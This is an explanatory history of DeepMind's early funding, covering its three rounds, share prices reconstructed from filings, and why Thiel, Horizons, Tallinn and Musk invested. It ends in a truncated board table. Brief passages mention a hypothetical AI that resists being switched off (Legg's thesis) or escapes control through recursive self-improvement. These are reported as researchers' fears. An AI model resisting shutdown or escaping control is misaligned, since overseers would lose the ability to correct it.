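# DeepMind's early investors, 2010–2013: who paid, on what terms, and what they got

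## How DeepMind found its first investors

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence company in London. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. Until the sale, a small group of outside investors funded the company. They included Founders Fund, the venture capital firm of the American investor Peter Thiel; Horizons Ventures, which invests for the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; and Elon Musk.

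The three founders had very different backgrounds. Hassabis was a chess master at thirteen and a lead programmer on the video game *Theme Park* at seventeen. He later started a games studio, which closed in 2005, and then took a doctorate in neuroscience. Legg, a New Zealander, had written a doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, which ended with a warning that a sufficiently capable machine would by default resist being switched off. Suleyman had no technical training. He had co-founded a telephone helpline for young Muslims, worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London and helped start a conflict resolution consultancy. These details come from tianpan.co's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a blogger's long summary of the journalist Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, which has the same title.

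They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do whatever a human brain can do. Fast Company describes the goal as algorithms that could at least match human cognitive ability. Hassabis's slogan, quoted in AI Book Review, was "Solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else."

### What venture investors buy, and why few wanted this

A young company with no income can rarely borrow, so it raises money by selling part of itself. In a funding round, it creates new shares and sells them to investors at a negotiated price. DeepMind held three such rounds: Series A in 2011, Series B in 2011–12 and Series C in 2013. The post-money valuation is the price per share multiplied by the number of shares after the round. Venture investors usually ask for preferred shares, which carry rights that the founders' ordinary shares lack, such as conversion into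 ordinary shares at a protected rate.

Each new round dilutes earlier shareholders, meaning they own a smaller fraction of the company, but they don't lose money if the share price rises fast enough. If the founders of a hypothetical company hold 60 shares and an investor buys 40 new ones at £1 each, the investor owns 40 per cent of a company with a post-money valuation of £100. If the company later sells 25 more shares at £4 each to someone else, the first investor's stake falls to 32 per cent (40 of 125 shares), but those 40 shares are now worth £160 on paper.

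Dilution can still reduce an investor's influence. In 2026 Mallaby, who wrote a history of venture capital before he wrote about Hassabis, gave the podcaster Tim Ferriss the example of Bill Gurley, whose firm Benchmark was an early investor in the ride-hailing company Uber. Gurley served on Uber's board but lost influence when later investors diluted him, and he regained it only by rallying other unhappy investors against the chief executive. Investors usually keep a say through a seat on the board of directors, which votes on a company's major decisions. Luke Nosek, a partner at Founders Fund, got a seat on DeepMind's board.

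DeepMind was a poor fit for venture capital. A venture fund typically runs for ten years and needs its companies to be sold or listed on a stock exchange within that time, according to tianpan.co. Hassabis was proposing research that might take decades. He wanted what tianpan.co calls "a research institution that happened to be incorporated as a company". AI also attracted little interest in 2010, after half a century of research had produced nothing close to a human brain, according to Metz, Weise and colleagues in the New York Times article *Ego, fear and money* (2023). Mallaby sums up the period by saying that AI could not yet recognise a photograph of a cat.

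"Finding initial funding for this was very hard," Hassabis later recalled. Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026), written by an angel investor (someone who puts their own money into young companies), quotes that remark and argues that the refusals were more reasonable than they now look, since the company had no product and no revenue. The case for investing was the general one for venture capital, that an investor can lose only the stake but a rare success can repay it many times over. That argument applies to any long shot and gave nobody a particular reason to choose DeepMind, so Hassabis needed an investor who already cared about artificial intelligence.

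### The approach to Thiel

Thiel was an obvious candidate. He had grown rich from PayPal and an early investment in Facebook, and he was fascinated by the singularity, an imagined moment when intelligent technology escapes human control. He had also funded much of the small community that discussed it. ABS News Service's *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), a fuller text of the same New York Times article, describes how his money helped Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, expand his laboratory and create an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Yudkowsky led the Rationalists, a community that hoped AI might cure cancer but feared that machines more intelligent than people could turn on their makers.

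Yudkowsky made the final introduction to Thiel. In the newspaper's account, one of Hassabis's co-founders had met Yudkowsky years earlier, and Yudkowsky got the founders speaking slots at the 2010 summit, which guaranteed them an invitation to the party at Thiel's San Francisco house. There he introduced Hassabis to Thiel. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, which retells Mallaby's version, the co-founder was Legg, and he introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the summit itself. The two accounts are compatible, and neither describes Yudkowsky arguing for the investment, though both credit him with the connection to Thiel.

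Hassabis expected many of the guests to be after Thiel's money, so he aimed only to get a second meeting. He knew that Thiel loved chess, and instead of describing his company, he talked about the bishop and the knight. He suggested that chess is so rich partly because of the tension between these two pieces, which players consider equal in value although they move very differently. Thiel invited the founders back the next day, and soon after that meeting he and his firm agreed to invest about £1.4 million.

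The accounts differ on several details:

- **Preparation.** Hassabis told the New York Times that he had been preparing for the meeting for a year. To the Sunday Times, in an interview that a news report reposted on Coggle describes, he spoke of months of thought about how to use "literally one minute" with Thiel.
- **Who pitched.** The newspaper has all three founders in the kitchen. In Millicosm's retelling of Mallaby, Hassabis and Legg made the trip to America, and there is no mention of Suleyman on it.
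- **Speed.** In a 2017 talk, which Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023) quotes, Hassabis said that Thiel "decided to invest within the first meeting". The New York Times has only "soon". The summary of Mallaby's book has a decision in a single meeting and an investment "within months".

These details do not seriously conflict. An investor can decide in one meeting and pay months later, and the Series A shares do date from 2011. But the agreement between the accounts is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because much of the chess story rests on Hassabis's memory. He gave the interviews to both newspapers, gave the 2017 talk, and spoke with Mallaby for more than thirty hours. Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021) is not an independent source either, because Metz is also the first-named reporter on the New York Times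 article.

Mallaby credits Nosek with making the deal happen, whereas Hassabis's and the newspaper's accounts focus on Thiel. Mallaby told Ferriss that Thiel was interested but "at arm's length", and that Nosek was the enthusiast "who got Founders Fund across the line".

### London or Silicon Valley

Thiel wanted DeepMind to move to California. Hassabis said in the 2017 talk, also reported in Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, that Thiel had never invested outside the United States, perhaps not even outside the West Coast, and thought the power of Silicon Valley was "sort of mythical". According to AI Book Review, Mallaby's book includes a remark by Thiel that investing in British AI was like investing in Cambodia. Speaking to Ferriss, Mallaby attributed the doubt to the other partners at Founders Fund as well, and said Somalia instead of Cambodia,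 which seems to be his own paraphrase.

In his published remarks from 2017, Hassabis said only that there were "good reasons to be in London". Reviews and summaries of Mallaby's book give three. The strongest was recruitment, because in London DeepMind could hire the best researchers from European universities "under the radar" of American rivals. The second was distance from investors who expected revenue plans and quarterly milestones, which helped the founders but is unlikely to have persuaded a venture capitalist. The third was closer to patriotism. Hassabis told Mallaby, "I wanted to show you could build a deep tech company in Britain," and added that he supposed he was "rooting for the underdog".

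The sources again differ on who secured the investment. Hassabis said of Thiel, "Eventually we convinced him." Mallaby credits Nosek, who told his partners that they had to do the deal and that he would fly to London for the board meetings himself. Both accounts can be true. Nosek's offer also dealt with a practical problem that the founders could not have solved by argument, since someone from the firm had to monitor a company eight time zones away, and Thiel doubted that sitting on boards was a good use of a partner's time.

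### Why Founders Fund said yes, and then hesitated

Nosek was interested partly because he had championed Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, inside Founders Fund. By 2010, Mallaby says, he was looking for the next Musk, and Hassabis seemed to fit. Thiel told Mallaby that people of this kind have one company in them, and that Hassabis's was to build AGI. Hassabis would have done the work at a university if one could have supported it. Investors prize such founders because they are unlikely to give up.

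A *Book review* of Mallaby on the forum LessWrong says Thiel was comfortable with the 2010 investment partly because it was "a clearly contrarian stance". His firm's rules suited such bets. Most venture partnerships vote on their investments, so a few doubters can sink a proposal. Thiel thought voting would fill the portfolio with companies nobody objected to, when nearly all the profit in venture capital comes from a few improbable successes. He therefore let partners act on their own conviction, according to a passage of Mallaby's book that Ferriss read aloud. Under a voting rule, Nosek's enthusiasm might well not have been enough to secure the investment.

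Tallinn and Musk gave fear of AI as a reason for their own investments, but it is not part of any of these explanations. Thiel had spent time with people who feared AI, and he had paid for their conference, but he and Nosek seem to have been backing an unusual founder with an unfashionable idea.

That motive weakened as the rounds grew. The other partners began to ask whether there would ever be a product. Hassabis found the question maddening. He told Mallaby that AGI would transform every product, so anyone who asked which one he planned to sell had not understood it. Nosek returned from each London board meeting with renewed enthusiasm and argued with colleagues who had not been there. The LessWrong reviewer draws a different explanation from the same book, that by late 2012 Thiel found DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer accepts the first complaint but calls the second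 "bizarre" for that date. Whichever reason mattered more, Founders Fund withdrew at the last minute from leading Series C, which would have meant taking a large part of the round and so giving other investors the confidence to join. It still bought some shares.

### Horizons Ventures

Founders Fund left a gap that Horizons Ventures could fill. A University of Hong Kong release describes Horizons as Li Ka-shing's private investment arm. The South China Morning Post's *Li Ka-shing's bet on the future is synthetic biology* counts Horizons co-founder Solina Chau among the first investors in Facebook, Spotify and Siri, the voice assistant that Apple later bought.

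Chau brought the DeepMind deal to Horizons. According to tianpan.co, she and Hassabis met in 2012 and quickly got along. DeepMind first offered her a small $2.5 million part of its Series C, but she wanted more. When Nosek called to say his partners would not lead the round, Suleyman went back to Chau, who invested $13.6 million, more than Founders Fund did.

The only reported reason for Chau's decision is that she was interested in the science itself, while other investors wanted to see a plan for products. This is plausible, and it would explain why the question that troubled the partners at Founders Fund did not stop her. But the account comes from a blogger summarising a biographer, not from Chau or Horizons. She may have had other motives, such as thinking that the shares were cheap.

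The 2013 round is the better-supported date for Horizons' investment, although some chronologies place it two years earlier. Timelines' *Timeline of DeepMind*, citing the business database Crunchbase, records that DeepMind raised an undisclosed sum from Founders Fund and Horizons Ventures on 1 February 2011. But Horizons does not appear among the shareholders in DeepMind's 2011 annual return, the yearly document in which a UK company then had to list them. The list cannot rule out an indirect stake, because it includes several holding companies whose owners the return does not show, but no evidence connects any of them to Horizons. And if Chau first met Hassabis in 2012, she could hardly have backed him in February 2011.

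## The three funding rounds: prices, amounts and terms

That chronology's February 2011 date for Founders Fund is about right. DeepMind issued its first preferred shares on 25 February 2011. A UK company that issues new shares must report the date, the number of shares, the price and the resulting total share capital to Companies House, the national company register. These forms are public, and Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* lists them in order, along with the annual returns.

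UK shares have a nominal value, a face value that has little to do with their worth. DeepMind's was £0.0001 per share, so dividing its share capital by £0.0001 gives the number of issued shares. After the February 2011 sale, the company had share capital of £638.38 and 6,383,752 shares. The share premium in the accounts provides a check on the prices, because it is the amount investors paid above nominal value. All DeepMind's shares had a combined nominal value of less than £1,700 at the sale to Google, so the share premium is very nearly the total the company raised.

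The filings give the share numbers and, for Series A and Series B, the prices. The sums raised, the valuations and most of the percentages are calculated from those figures. The Series C price is inferred and less certain.

### Series A

DeepMind prepared for the sale by splitting its shares into smaller ones on 22 December 2010. Two months later it sold 2,996,998 preferred shares at £0.5714 each:

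2,996,998 × £0.5714 = £1.71 million

Founders Fund bought 2,471,998 of these shares for £1.41 million through three legally separate funds, as venture firms often do. The amount matches the £1.4 million in the press accounts. The purchase gave the firm 38.7 per cent of the company, a large stake for a first investor. The neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio took 175,000 shares, which at that price cost £99,995. The other 350,000 preferred shares brought in about £200,000.

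DeepMind also seems to have sold some ordinary shares, which would bring the total to about £2.05 million. The extra £340,000 or so would have bought roughly 590,000 shares at the Series A price.

The post-money valuation was about £3.6 million (6,383,752 shares × £0.5714). Nosek joined the board soon afterwards, and Companies House received notice of his appointment on 11 April 2011.

### Series B

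DeepMind's share price rose to more than six times the Series A price within ten months. Between 28 December 2011 and 12 March 2012, the company issued 4,198,594 shares at £3.5237 each, raising £14.8 million.

The money came in five instalments. The capital figures in the Companies House entries imply that the company issued about 2.68 million shares on the first date, for £9.4 million, and another 1.13 million on 24 February, for £4 million. Three smaller allotments made up the remaining £1.4 million. Rounds often close in stages, with later investors joining at the price the first ones agreed. On 27 January 2012, DeepMind filed its form for the December shares and registered Tallinn as a director.

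After the round DeepMind had 10,582,346 issued shares, which gives a post-money valuation of £37.3 million, ten times the Series A figure. That overstates how much more highly investors now rated the company, because it includes the £14.8 million they had just put in. Without that money, they valued DeepMind, which still had no product, at £22.5 million, about six times the Series A figure.

Poggio, for example, invested early and bought no more shares. His 175,000 shares fell from 2.7 per cent of the company to 1.7 per cent, while their value on paper rose from £100,000 to about £617,000.

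The share premium supports these figures. It was £16.7 million before the 2013 allotments, close to the £16.85 million calculated for the first two rounds together. Fees for issuing the shares could explain the difference, since UK law lets a company deduct them from the premium.

### Series C and the other shares of 2013

The third round is harder to reconstruct because Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* lists new shares on 28 March, 16 April, 14 June and 2 December 2013 without labelling any of them Series C. That name comes from accounts of Mallaby's book. The first three allotments best fit his story, since they came a few months after Thiel's doubts of late 2012.

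Over the year the share premium rose by £24.7 million, from £16.7 million to £41.4 million, while DeepMind created about 4.92 million new shares. That is an average of about £5 a share. This would be the Series C price if investors had bought all the new shares, but they probably did not.

The December allotment of about 2,414,600 shares is a reason to doubt this. Between the 2012 annual return and the sale to Google, the combined holding of Hassabis, Suleyman and Legg grew by 2,414,683 shares. The two numbers differ by less than a hundred, so the December shares almost certainly went to the founders. The investors' round would then consist of the 2,509,230 shares that DeepMind issued between March and June.

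Musk's holding provides a check on the price of those shares. He owned 505,051 at the sale, and the sum usually attributed to him is $5 million. If that money bought all of his shares, he paid $9.90 for each, to within a thousandth of a cent. At the same price, the 1,515,149 shares allotted in March would have cost $14,999,975, which is $15 million allowing for rounding. Two round sums at the same price are unlikely to be a coincidence. The share counts alone don't determine the price, since half the money at half the price would buy the same number of shares, so the $9.90 figure depends on the reported $5 million.

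They also leave the currency open. DeepMind had priced its earlier rounds in pounds, and the accounts are compatible with either currency:

If the price was $9.90, or about £6.50 at the time, the spring shares raised $24.8 million, roughly £16.2 million. The December shares must then account for the other £8.5 million of share premium, or about £3.50 a share. That is close to the Series B price, so the founders might have been using a right to buy at the old price. About £8.5 million is a lot for three people to find, though they could have borrowed it or deferred payment.

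If the price was £9.90, the spring shares raised £24.8 million, which accounts for the whole increase. The founders would have paid almost nothing in December, and Musk would have invested £5 million, worth more than $7.5 million at the time. The usual figure for his investment would come from confusing pounds with dollars.

The table uses the dollar price because it agrees with reports about Musk. The case for that price is not strong, however, and a price in pounds would raise the Series C valuation by about half, to £130 million.

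| Round | Shares issued | New shares | Price per share | Raised (calculated) | Issued shares afterwards | Post-money valuation (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 25 February 2011 | 2,996,998 preferred | £0.5714 | £1.71m, or about £2.05m with ordinary shares | 6,383,752 | £3.6m |
| Series B | 28 December 2011 to 12 March 2012 | 4,198,594 | £3.5237 | £14.8m | 10,582,346 | £37.3m |
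| Series C | 28 March to 14 June 2013 | 2,509,230 | $9.90, about £6.50 (inferred) | $24.8m, about £16.2m | 13,091,576 | $130m, about £85m |

These prices allow a rough estimate of what Founders Fund spent. It held 4,490,487 shares at the sale, 2,018,489 more than it bought in Series A. If it bought all the additional shares from the company, they cost at least £7.1 million, because Series B was the cheaper of the two later rounds, so it spent at least £8.5 million in total. The upper limit depends on how much of Series C was left after Horizons and Musk had invested. Assuming Horizons invested the reported $13.6 million, Founders Fund could have spent at most about £10.4 million in total at a Series C price of $9.90 a share, or about £15.5 million at £9.90.

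### What rights came with the shares

DeepMind's preferred shares carried one vote for each ordinary share they could convert into. They were not redeemable, so investors could not require the company to buy them back. An investor who wanted to cash out had to find a buyer for the shares or wait for the whole company to be sold.

Each preferred share was convertible into a number of ordinary shares equal to its purchase price divided by a conversion price. The two prices normally start out equal, so one preferred share converts into one ordinary share. If the company later has to sell shares at a lower price, the conversion price can fall, and each preferred share then converts into more ordinary shares.

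Suppose an investor pays £400 for 100 preferred shares at £4 each, and the company later sells new shares at £2. If the investor's shares still converted one for one, they would be worth £200. If the conversion price falls to £3.20, each preferred share converts into 1.25 ordinary shares (£4 ÷ £3.20), and the investor has 125 shares worth £250. If it falls to £2, the investor has 200 shares, worth the original £400 on paper. The extra shares reduce the fraction of the company held by ordinary shareholders, usually the founders and employees. They also give the investor a larger share of the votes, because each preferred share carries as many votes as the ordinary shares it converts into.

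Venture investors accept a partial reduction more often than a full one. A company sets out the exact method in its articles of association, the legal document that governs how it is run. DeepMind filed new articles with its Series A paperwork.

The investors had little need of this protection because the price rose in every round. The shares issued to the founders in December 2013 may be an exception. If the founders paid less than the Series C investors had, the Series C conversion price could in principle have fallen, unless the investors waived the adjustment or the articles exempted founders' shares, as articles often do. DeepMind filed resolutions at Companies House on 16 December and a notice of a change in share rights three days later. These filings may relate to the founders' shares or to preparations for the sale.

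The known terms do not include a liquidation preference. This right, very common in venture capital, lets investors get their original investment back before ordinary shareholders receive anything when a company is sold or closed. Its absence is weak evidence that DeepMind's investors had none, because such a right is usually set out in a company's articles of association.

In its simplest form, the preference would have made no difference to the payout. Investors would have had to choose between taking their original money back and converting into ordinary shares, and at the reported sale prices converting paid far more. A "participating" preference would have mattered, because it lets investors take their money back and then also share in what remains. On about £41 million of investment ($68 million at the January 2014 exchange rate), it would have given investors between a tenth and a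 sixth of the reported price before the rest was divided.

### Who owned DeepMind at the sale

DeepMind had 16,406,358 issued shares when Google bought it, about 900,000 more than after the December allotment. The increase may have come from employees exercising their options, as people usually do when a company is about to be sold.

Founders Fund was the largest shareholder, with 27.4 per cent. Of the founders, Hassabis had 3,435,605 shares (20.9 per cent), Suleyman 867,672 (5.3 per cent) and Legg 736,406 (4.5 per cent). Musk held his 3.1 per cent through a trust. Geoffrey Hinton, the University of Toronto academic who also worked for Google, had 13,126 shares, less than 0.1 per cent. These share counts come from Pulse, which took them from the annual return.

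The same article opens by claiming that Thiel's fund owned more shares than "all three of the startup's cofounders". The fund owned more than any one of them, but together they had 5,039,683 shares, or 30.7 per cent, which was 549,196 more than the fund. City A.M.'s *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* understates the fund's stake by calling Founders Fund a small investor, alongside Musk's trust, Tallinn and Nick D'Aloisio of Yahoo. Founders Fund owned more than a quarter of the company, though the description does suit Musk and Tallinn, whose stake was about 1 per cent.

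The claim about the three founders would have been correct a few months earlier. Before the December allotment they had 2,625,000 shares between them, about 20 per cent of the company. If Founders Fund had its full holding by then, it owned 34 per cent. The new shares raised the founders' stake to about 32 per cent and reduced the fund's to 29 per cent, less than two months before Google announced the purchase. Every other shareholder's percentage fell in the same proportion as the fund's.

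Horizons is missing from the published list of holdings, but its stake can be estimated from its reported investment of $13.6 million. If it paid $9.90 a share, it would have bought about 1.37 million shares, or 8.4 per cent of the company at the time of the sale. If it paid £9.90, it would have bought about 900,000 shares, or 5.5 per cent. Either stake would have been much larger than Musk's.

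## Why Tallinn and Musk funded a technology they feared

Jaan Tallinn already believed that advanced AI was dangerous when DeepMind was founded. He is an Estonian programmer who studied physics, ran a games company in the 1990s and then helped write the file-sharing program Kazaa, whose network technology led to Skype. He told the website Edge that seven people received founding shares when Skype became a separate company. Accounts differ on whether his fortune came from eBay's purchase of Skype in 2005 or from a second sale in 2009.

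Tallinn came across the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would later introduce Hassabis to Thiel, in 2007 or 2008, while still at Skype. About a thousand essays were scattered through a blog that Yudkowsky shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Tallinn told the podcast Manifold in April 2026 that he wrote software to put them in order, annotate their cryptic links and cut off each comment thread where Yudkowsky stopped replying. Reading them took him most of a year, according to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* He then emailed Yudkowsky, and in March 2009 they talked for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco airport. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023) describes Tallinn as a sceptic until that conversation.

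Tallinn was persuaded by the idea of recursive self-improvement, which the mathematician I. J. Good had proposed in 1965. A machine that is good at AI research can improve itself, which makes it better at AI research, and the cycle could run faster than people can follow. A laboratory accident might then produce a system that nobody could switch off. Tallinn has said that he treats an argument like a program and looks for the bug. When he can't find one, he gives the conclusion some probability.

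Tallinn's first fears about AI can't have come from investing in DeepMind, because he met Yudkowsky the year before Hassabis and his partners started the company. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) nonetheless attributes both his and Musk's first fears to their experience as DeepMind investors.

### His case for investing

Tallinn has explained in several interviews why someone with his fears would pay for AI research. Put together, the reasoning has four steps:

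1. A promising AI company will find investors whether or not worried people are among them.
2. A worried investor can therefore take a place that would otherwise go to someone indifferent to the danger. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he told Semafor.
3. A stake gives its owner access to the people building the technology. In 2024 he told Manifold that he invests "to basically have a voice in a company".
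4. Builders who keep hearing about the danger may become more careful.

He also made it a rule not to accelerate the companies he invested in. For that reason, he said, he was "always like a small investor".

Tallinn gave these explanations in 2023 and 2024, more than a decade after he first invested in DeepMind, and they may be tidier than his thinking was in 2011. But they fit his other activities at the time, as in 2012 he helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with an initial gift of about $200,000.

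They also fit the investor DeepMind already had. According to 1843's *DeepMind and Google*, Thiel said in a 2009 talk that he worried less about a robot uprising than about the singularity taking too long to arrive. That is close to the indifferent investor Tallinn had in mind. But Founders Fund had bought its 38.7 per cent ten months before the first Series B shares were issued, so Tallinn could not displace it and could at most keep out another investor.

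### A stake of about 1 per cent

Some accounts describe Tallinn as one of DeepMind's founding funders. In 2025 he corrected a forum post that said "DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel", replying that he had not taken part in Series A. His fund bought shares only in the two later rounds, and he put its final holding at "about 1%". He called the sentence "moderately misleading", and its writer agreed and changed it. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's short biography correctly calls him a former investor in DeepMind and a former director.

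The size of the stake gives a rough estimate of what he paid. One per cent of the shares at the sale was about 164,000. They would have cost £0.6 million if he had bought them all in Series B, and between £1.1 million and £1.6 million in Series C, depending on whether that round's price was in dollars or pounds. His fund therefore supplied between 1 and 4 per cent of the roughly £41 million DeepMind raised in total. Even the lowest estimate, £0.6 million, is several times his initial gift to the Cambridge centre.

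Tallinn's money displaced other money only if DeepMind had a fixed amount to raise and more willing investors than it needed. In that case, each pound he invested kept out a pound from someone else. Otherwise, his pounds were extra, and DeepMind could hire more people because of them. This makes his limit harder to keep than it sounds, because an investment avoids speeding a company up only to the extent that it displaces other money.

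The evidence on Series B is mixed. The price was six times that of Series A, which suggests that investors wanted the shares. But the round closed in five instalments over ten weeks, which may mean that DeepMind was still looking for some of the money. In Series C, Solina Chau of Horizons wanted more than DeepMind first offered her, so she might well have taken Tallinn's portion too. If so, Tallinn took shares that would otherwise have gone to an investor reportedly motivated by interest in the science, and she still ended up with a much larger stake than his.

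Displacing another investor also matters only if that investor would have used their influence badly, and one per cent of the votes gives an investor very little influence. An investor turned away from one AI company can also fund another. Tallinn's board seat helped his strategy more than his shares did.

### What he did with his access

Tallinn has known Hassabis since about 2011. He describes himself as someone who tries to "catalyze positive things" rather than coordinate them behind the scenes. He has relied mainly on his reputation. In 2018 he said that people who dismissed warnings about AI from unknown writers would listen to the same arguments from a man who had built Skype. The philosopher Huw Price, who founded the Cambridge centre with Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees, had heard the arguments many times before, but took them seriously because Tallinn, a practical software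 engineer, did.

Price was an outsider to AI, and what Tallinn's access achieved inside DeepMind is less clear. In his 2024 and 2026 interviews with Manifold, Tallinn does not name a decision that the company changed because of him. In the 2026 interview he said that he can't make a company do something it doesn't want to do. The host of the 2024 interview asked whether he had told the chief executive of Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, to stop. He replied that he didn't try, because "that wouldn't work".

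DeepMind was also an odd place to test whether access makes builders more careful, since its founders needed little persuading. Legg had already written about the danger in his thesis. An investor who shared that fear would have been listened to easily, but would also have had less to change.

He did learn how Hassabis hoped to handle the danger. Tallinn told Manifold that the plan was for DeepMind to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use that lead to make the technology safe. Under this plan, speeding DeepMind up was not a drawback as long as no one else came close. In 2026 Tallinn judged that the plan had stopped working once OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company xAI existed. People and ideas moved between the companies, none got far ahead, and any that slowed down would no longer have been competitive.

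### Did worried investors speed AI up?

Critics think the approach backfired. In February 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. He meant it partly as a compliment, and one of his reasons was that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone took the goal seriously. Altman had an obvious reason to tease a man who wanted companies like his to stop, but his claim about DeepMind fits the story of Thiel's party.

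The objection to Tallinn's investment has three parts. He gave money to a company that had struggled to raise any. He also lent it his reputation, which could presumably make investors take DeepMind seriously if it could make a philosopher take extinction seriously. Finally, DeepMind's success provoked rivals. Kahn says OpenAI began as "a kind of counterweight to Google and DeepMind", and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

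The money is the weakest part of the argument. The fund invested after Series A and supplied at most 4 per cent of the total, so it did not decide whether DeepMind survived. The correction to the forum post therefore matters to the argument as well as to the record. Other research was also advancing without DeepMind. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students in Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a neural network, and the large technology companies began hiring in earnest. DeepMind probably made the race start sooner, but it is hard to believe there would have been no race without it.

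The argument from reputation is harder to answer, because Tallinn's own account of how he works supports it. So does his explanation in 2018 of why he preferred to give money to nonprofits. He said that anyone who aims at both profit and the good of the world has to trade one against the other, which is a good reason to doubt that a shareholder can keep a company careful.

He has since gone further than some of his critics. In 2024 he called safety research "a double-edged sword", because companies use nearly every advance in understanding AI to make it more capable. By 2026 he was telling Manifold that "sign uncertainties are everywhere", meaning that a person working on AI can be fairly sure of having an effect but much less sure whether it will be good or bad.

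### "Plan A failed"

In April 2023, Tallinn said of the strategy, "Plan A failed." By then, according to Semafor, he had put more than $100 million into more than 100 startups. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but Anthropic and the other AI laboratories he had funded did not sign it. He saw a "dissonance" between their private worry and their public reluctance to act on it. The people he had gained access to agreed with him in conversation but kept developing AI.

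Tallinn's investment in Anthropic tested his limits more than his investment in DeepMind had. He led Anthropic's $124 million Series A in 2021, which is hard to reconcile with his statement in 2024 that he was always a small investor. He thought it was good to have a company focused on safety, but said that "on the other hand, this is proliferation".

Accounts differ on whether Tallinn or Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder, made the first approach. According to Semafor, Tallinn contacted Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI. According to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), a Russian-language retelling of a Forbes article, Amodei was looking for investors and approached Tallinn among others. The second version slightly strengthens Tallinn's case, since Amodei had other people to ask and might have raised the money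 without him.

Tallinn turned down a seat on Anthropic's board. He explained in 2026 that the seat would have conflicted with his work at the Future of Life Institute. He argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of Yudkowsky's research institute, to represent his concerns. As Anthropic grew, he said, each stakeholder had "less and less voice". He played no direct part in the company's 2026 decision to hold back its Mythos model, but he welcomed it as the first serious sign that a company could restrain itself.

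Tallinn's position has hardened since. *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (Dina, 2026) reports a BBC interview in which he said he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people do not keep AI under control. AI now helps to build more AI, he said, and "that process needs to stop". He would let people go on using existing models during a moratorium. Some critics of such calls suspect large developers of wanting rules that protect their lead, and others suspect that the dire predictions are advertising. Both suspicions could apply to Tallinn, since Forbes put his fortune at more than $20 billion after Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026. But a halt to training would presumably cost him a good part of that fortune, so his warnings are unlikely to be advertising.

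### Musk and Mars

Elon Musk learned of the danger from Hassabis, who was seeking his investment. According to the New York Times article of December 2023, they met at a conference organised by Thiel's fund, and Hassabis asked for a tour of SpaceX. Over lunch in the rocket factory's canteen in 2012, Musk explained that he planned to colonise Mars so that humanity could survive a disaster on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there and destroy them too. Musk had not considered that danger and was speechless. He soon invested.

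Vanity Fair had printed a different version in 2017. In it, the two men were arguing over who had the most important project in the world, and Musk himself brought up AI turning on humanity as one reason to have a refuge on Mars. Hassabis answered that the AI would simply follow people there. Musk already feared AI in this version, and the remark undermined his plan for escaping it, whereas in the newspaper's version the remark gave him the fear. Musk's lawyers wrote in his 2024 complaint against OpenAI that he became increasingly concerned about AI after the conversation, which is consistent with both versions.

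"Soon" probably means some months. DeepMind issued no shares between the close of Series B in March 2012 and March 2013, and the size of Musk's holding fits the price inferred for the 2013 round.

Musk has consistently said that he invested to follow AI's progress. In June 2014, five months after Google announced it was buying DeepMind, he told CNBC that he had not been looking for a return and liked to "keep an eye on what's going on" in AI. He told Vanity Fair that the stake gave him "more visibility into the rate at which things were improving". This is easy to believe, since the $5 million usually attributed to him was small relative to his wealth. But he gave this explanation only after the sale, and his attempt to buy DeepMind himself suggests that by the end he wanted to do more than observe.

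Musk's aim was much easier to achieve through an investment than Tallinn's. He only wanted to watch, so he didn't need to displace or persuade anyone, and a small shareholder can learn a good deal from a company's reports and its founders. By that standard, his investment succeeded. But watching makes a technology safer only if the watcher can act on what he sees, and Musk acted by helping to start OpenAI in 2015.

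Tallinn had a theory of how his money would help, and he has said that events proved it wrong. He says Hassabis's plan was for a single careful company to get far enough ahead that it could slow down, and he blames OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic for ending that plan. Musk went on to co-found OpenAI and found xAI, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round.

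## What the investors could influence, and what they earned from the sale

By the summer of 2013, outsiders held half the seats on DeepMind's board. The list of directors at Companies House shows when each joined. Nosek became a director on 23 February 2011, two days before DeepMind issued the Series A shares. Tallinn joined on 23 December 2011, five days before the first Series B shares were issued. Bart Swanson joined on 11 June 2013, three days before the last of that spring's share allotments.

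Swanson probably represented Horizons. Seasoned's short biography *Bart Swanson* describes him as an adviser to Horizons and a former director of DeepMind, but doesn't connect the two roles. The timing suggests a connection, because Horizons had just become one of the largest Series C investors, and such investors normally ask for a board seat. Swanson had also chaired Summly, an app company whose founder, Nick D'Aloisio, owned DeepMind shares.

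### Did the founders control the board?

Pulse quoted a DeepMind spokesperson as saying in 2017 that "the founders always held a board majority". If each director had one vote, the founders held a majority for only about half of the 35 months between Nosek's arrival and the sale.

| Period | Founders on the board | Other directors |
|---|---|---|
| 7 December 2010 to 23 February 2011 | Hassabis | None |
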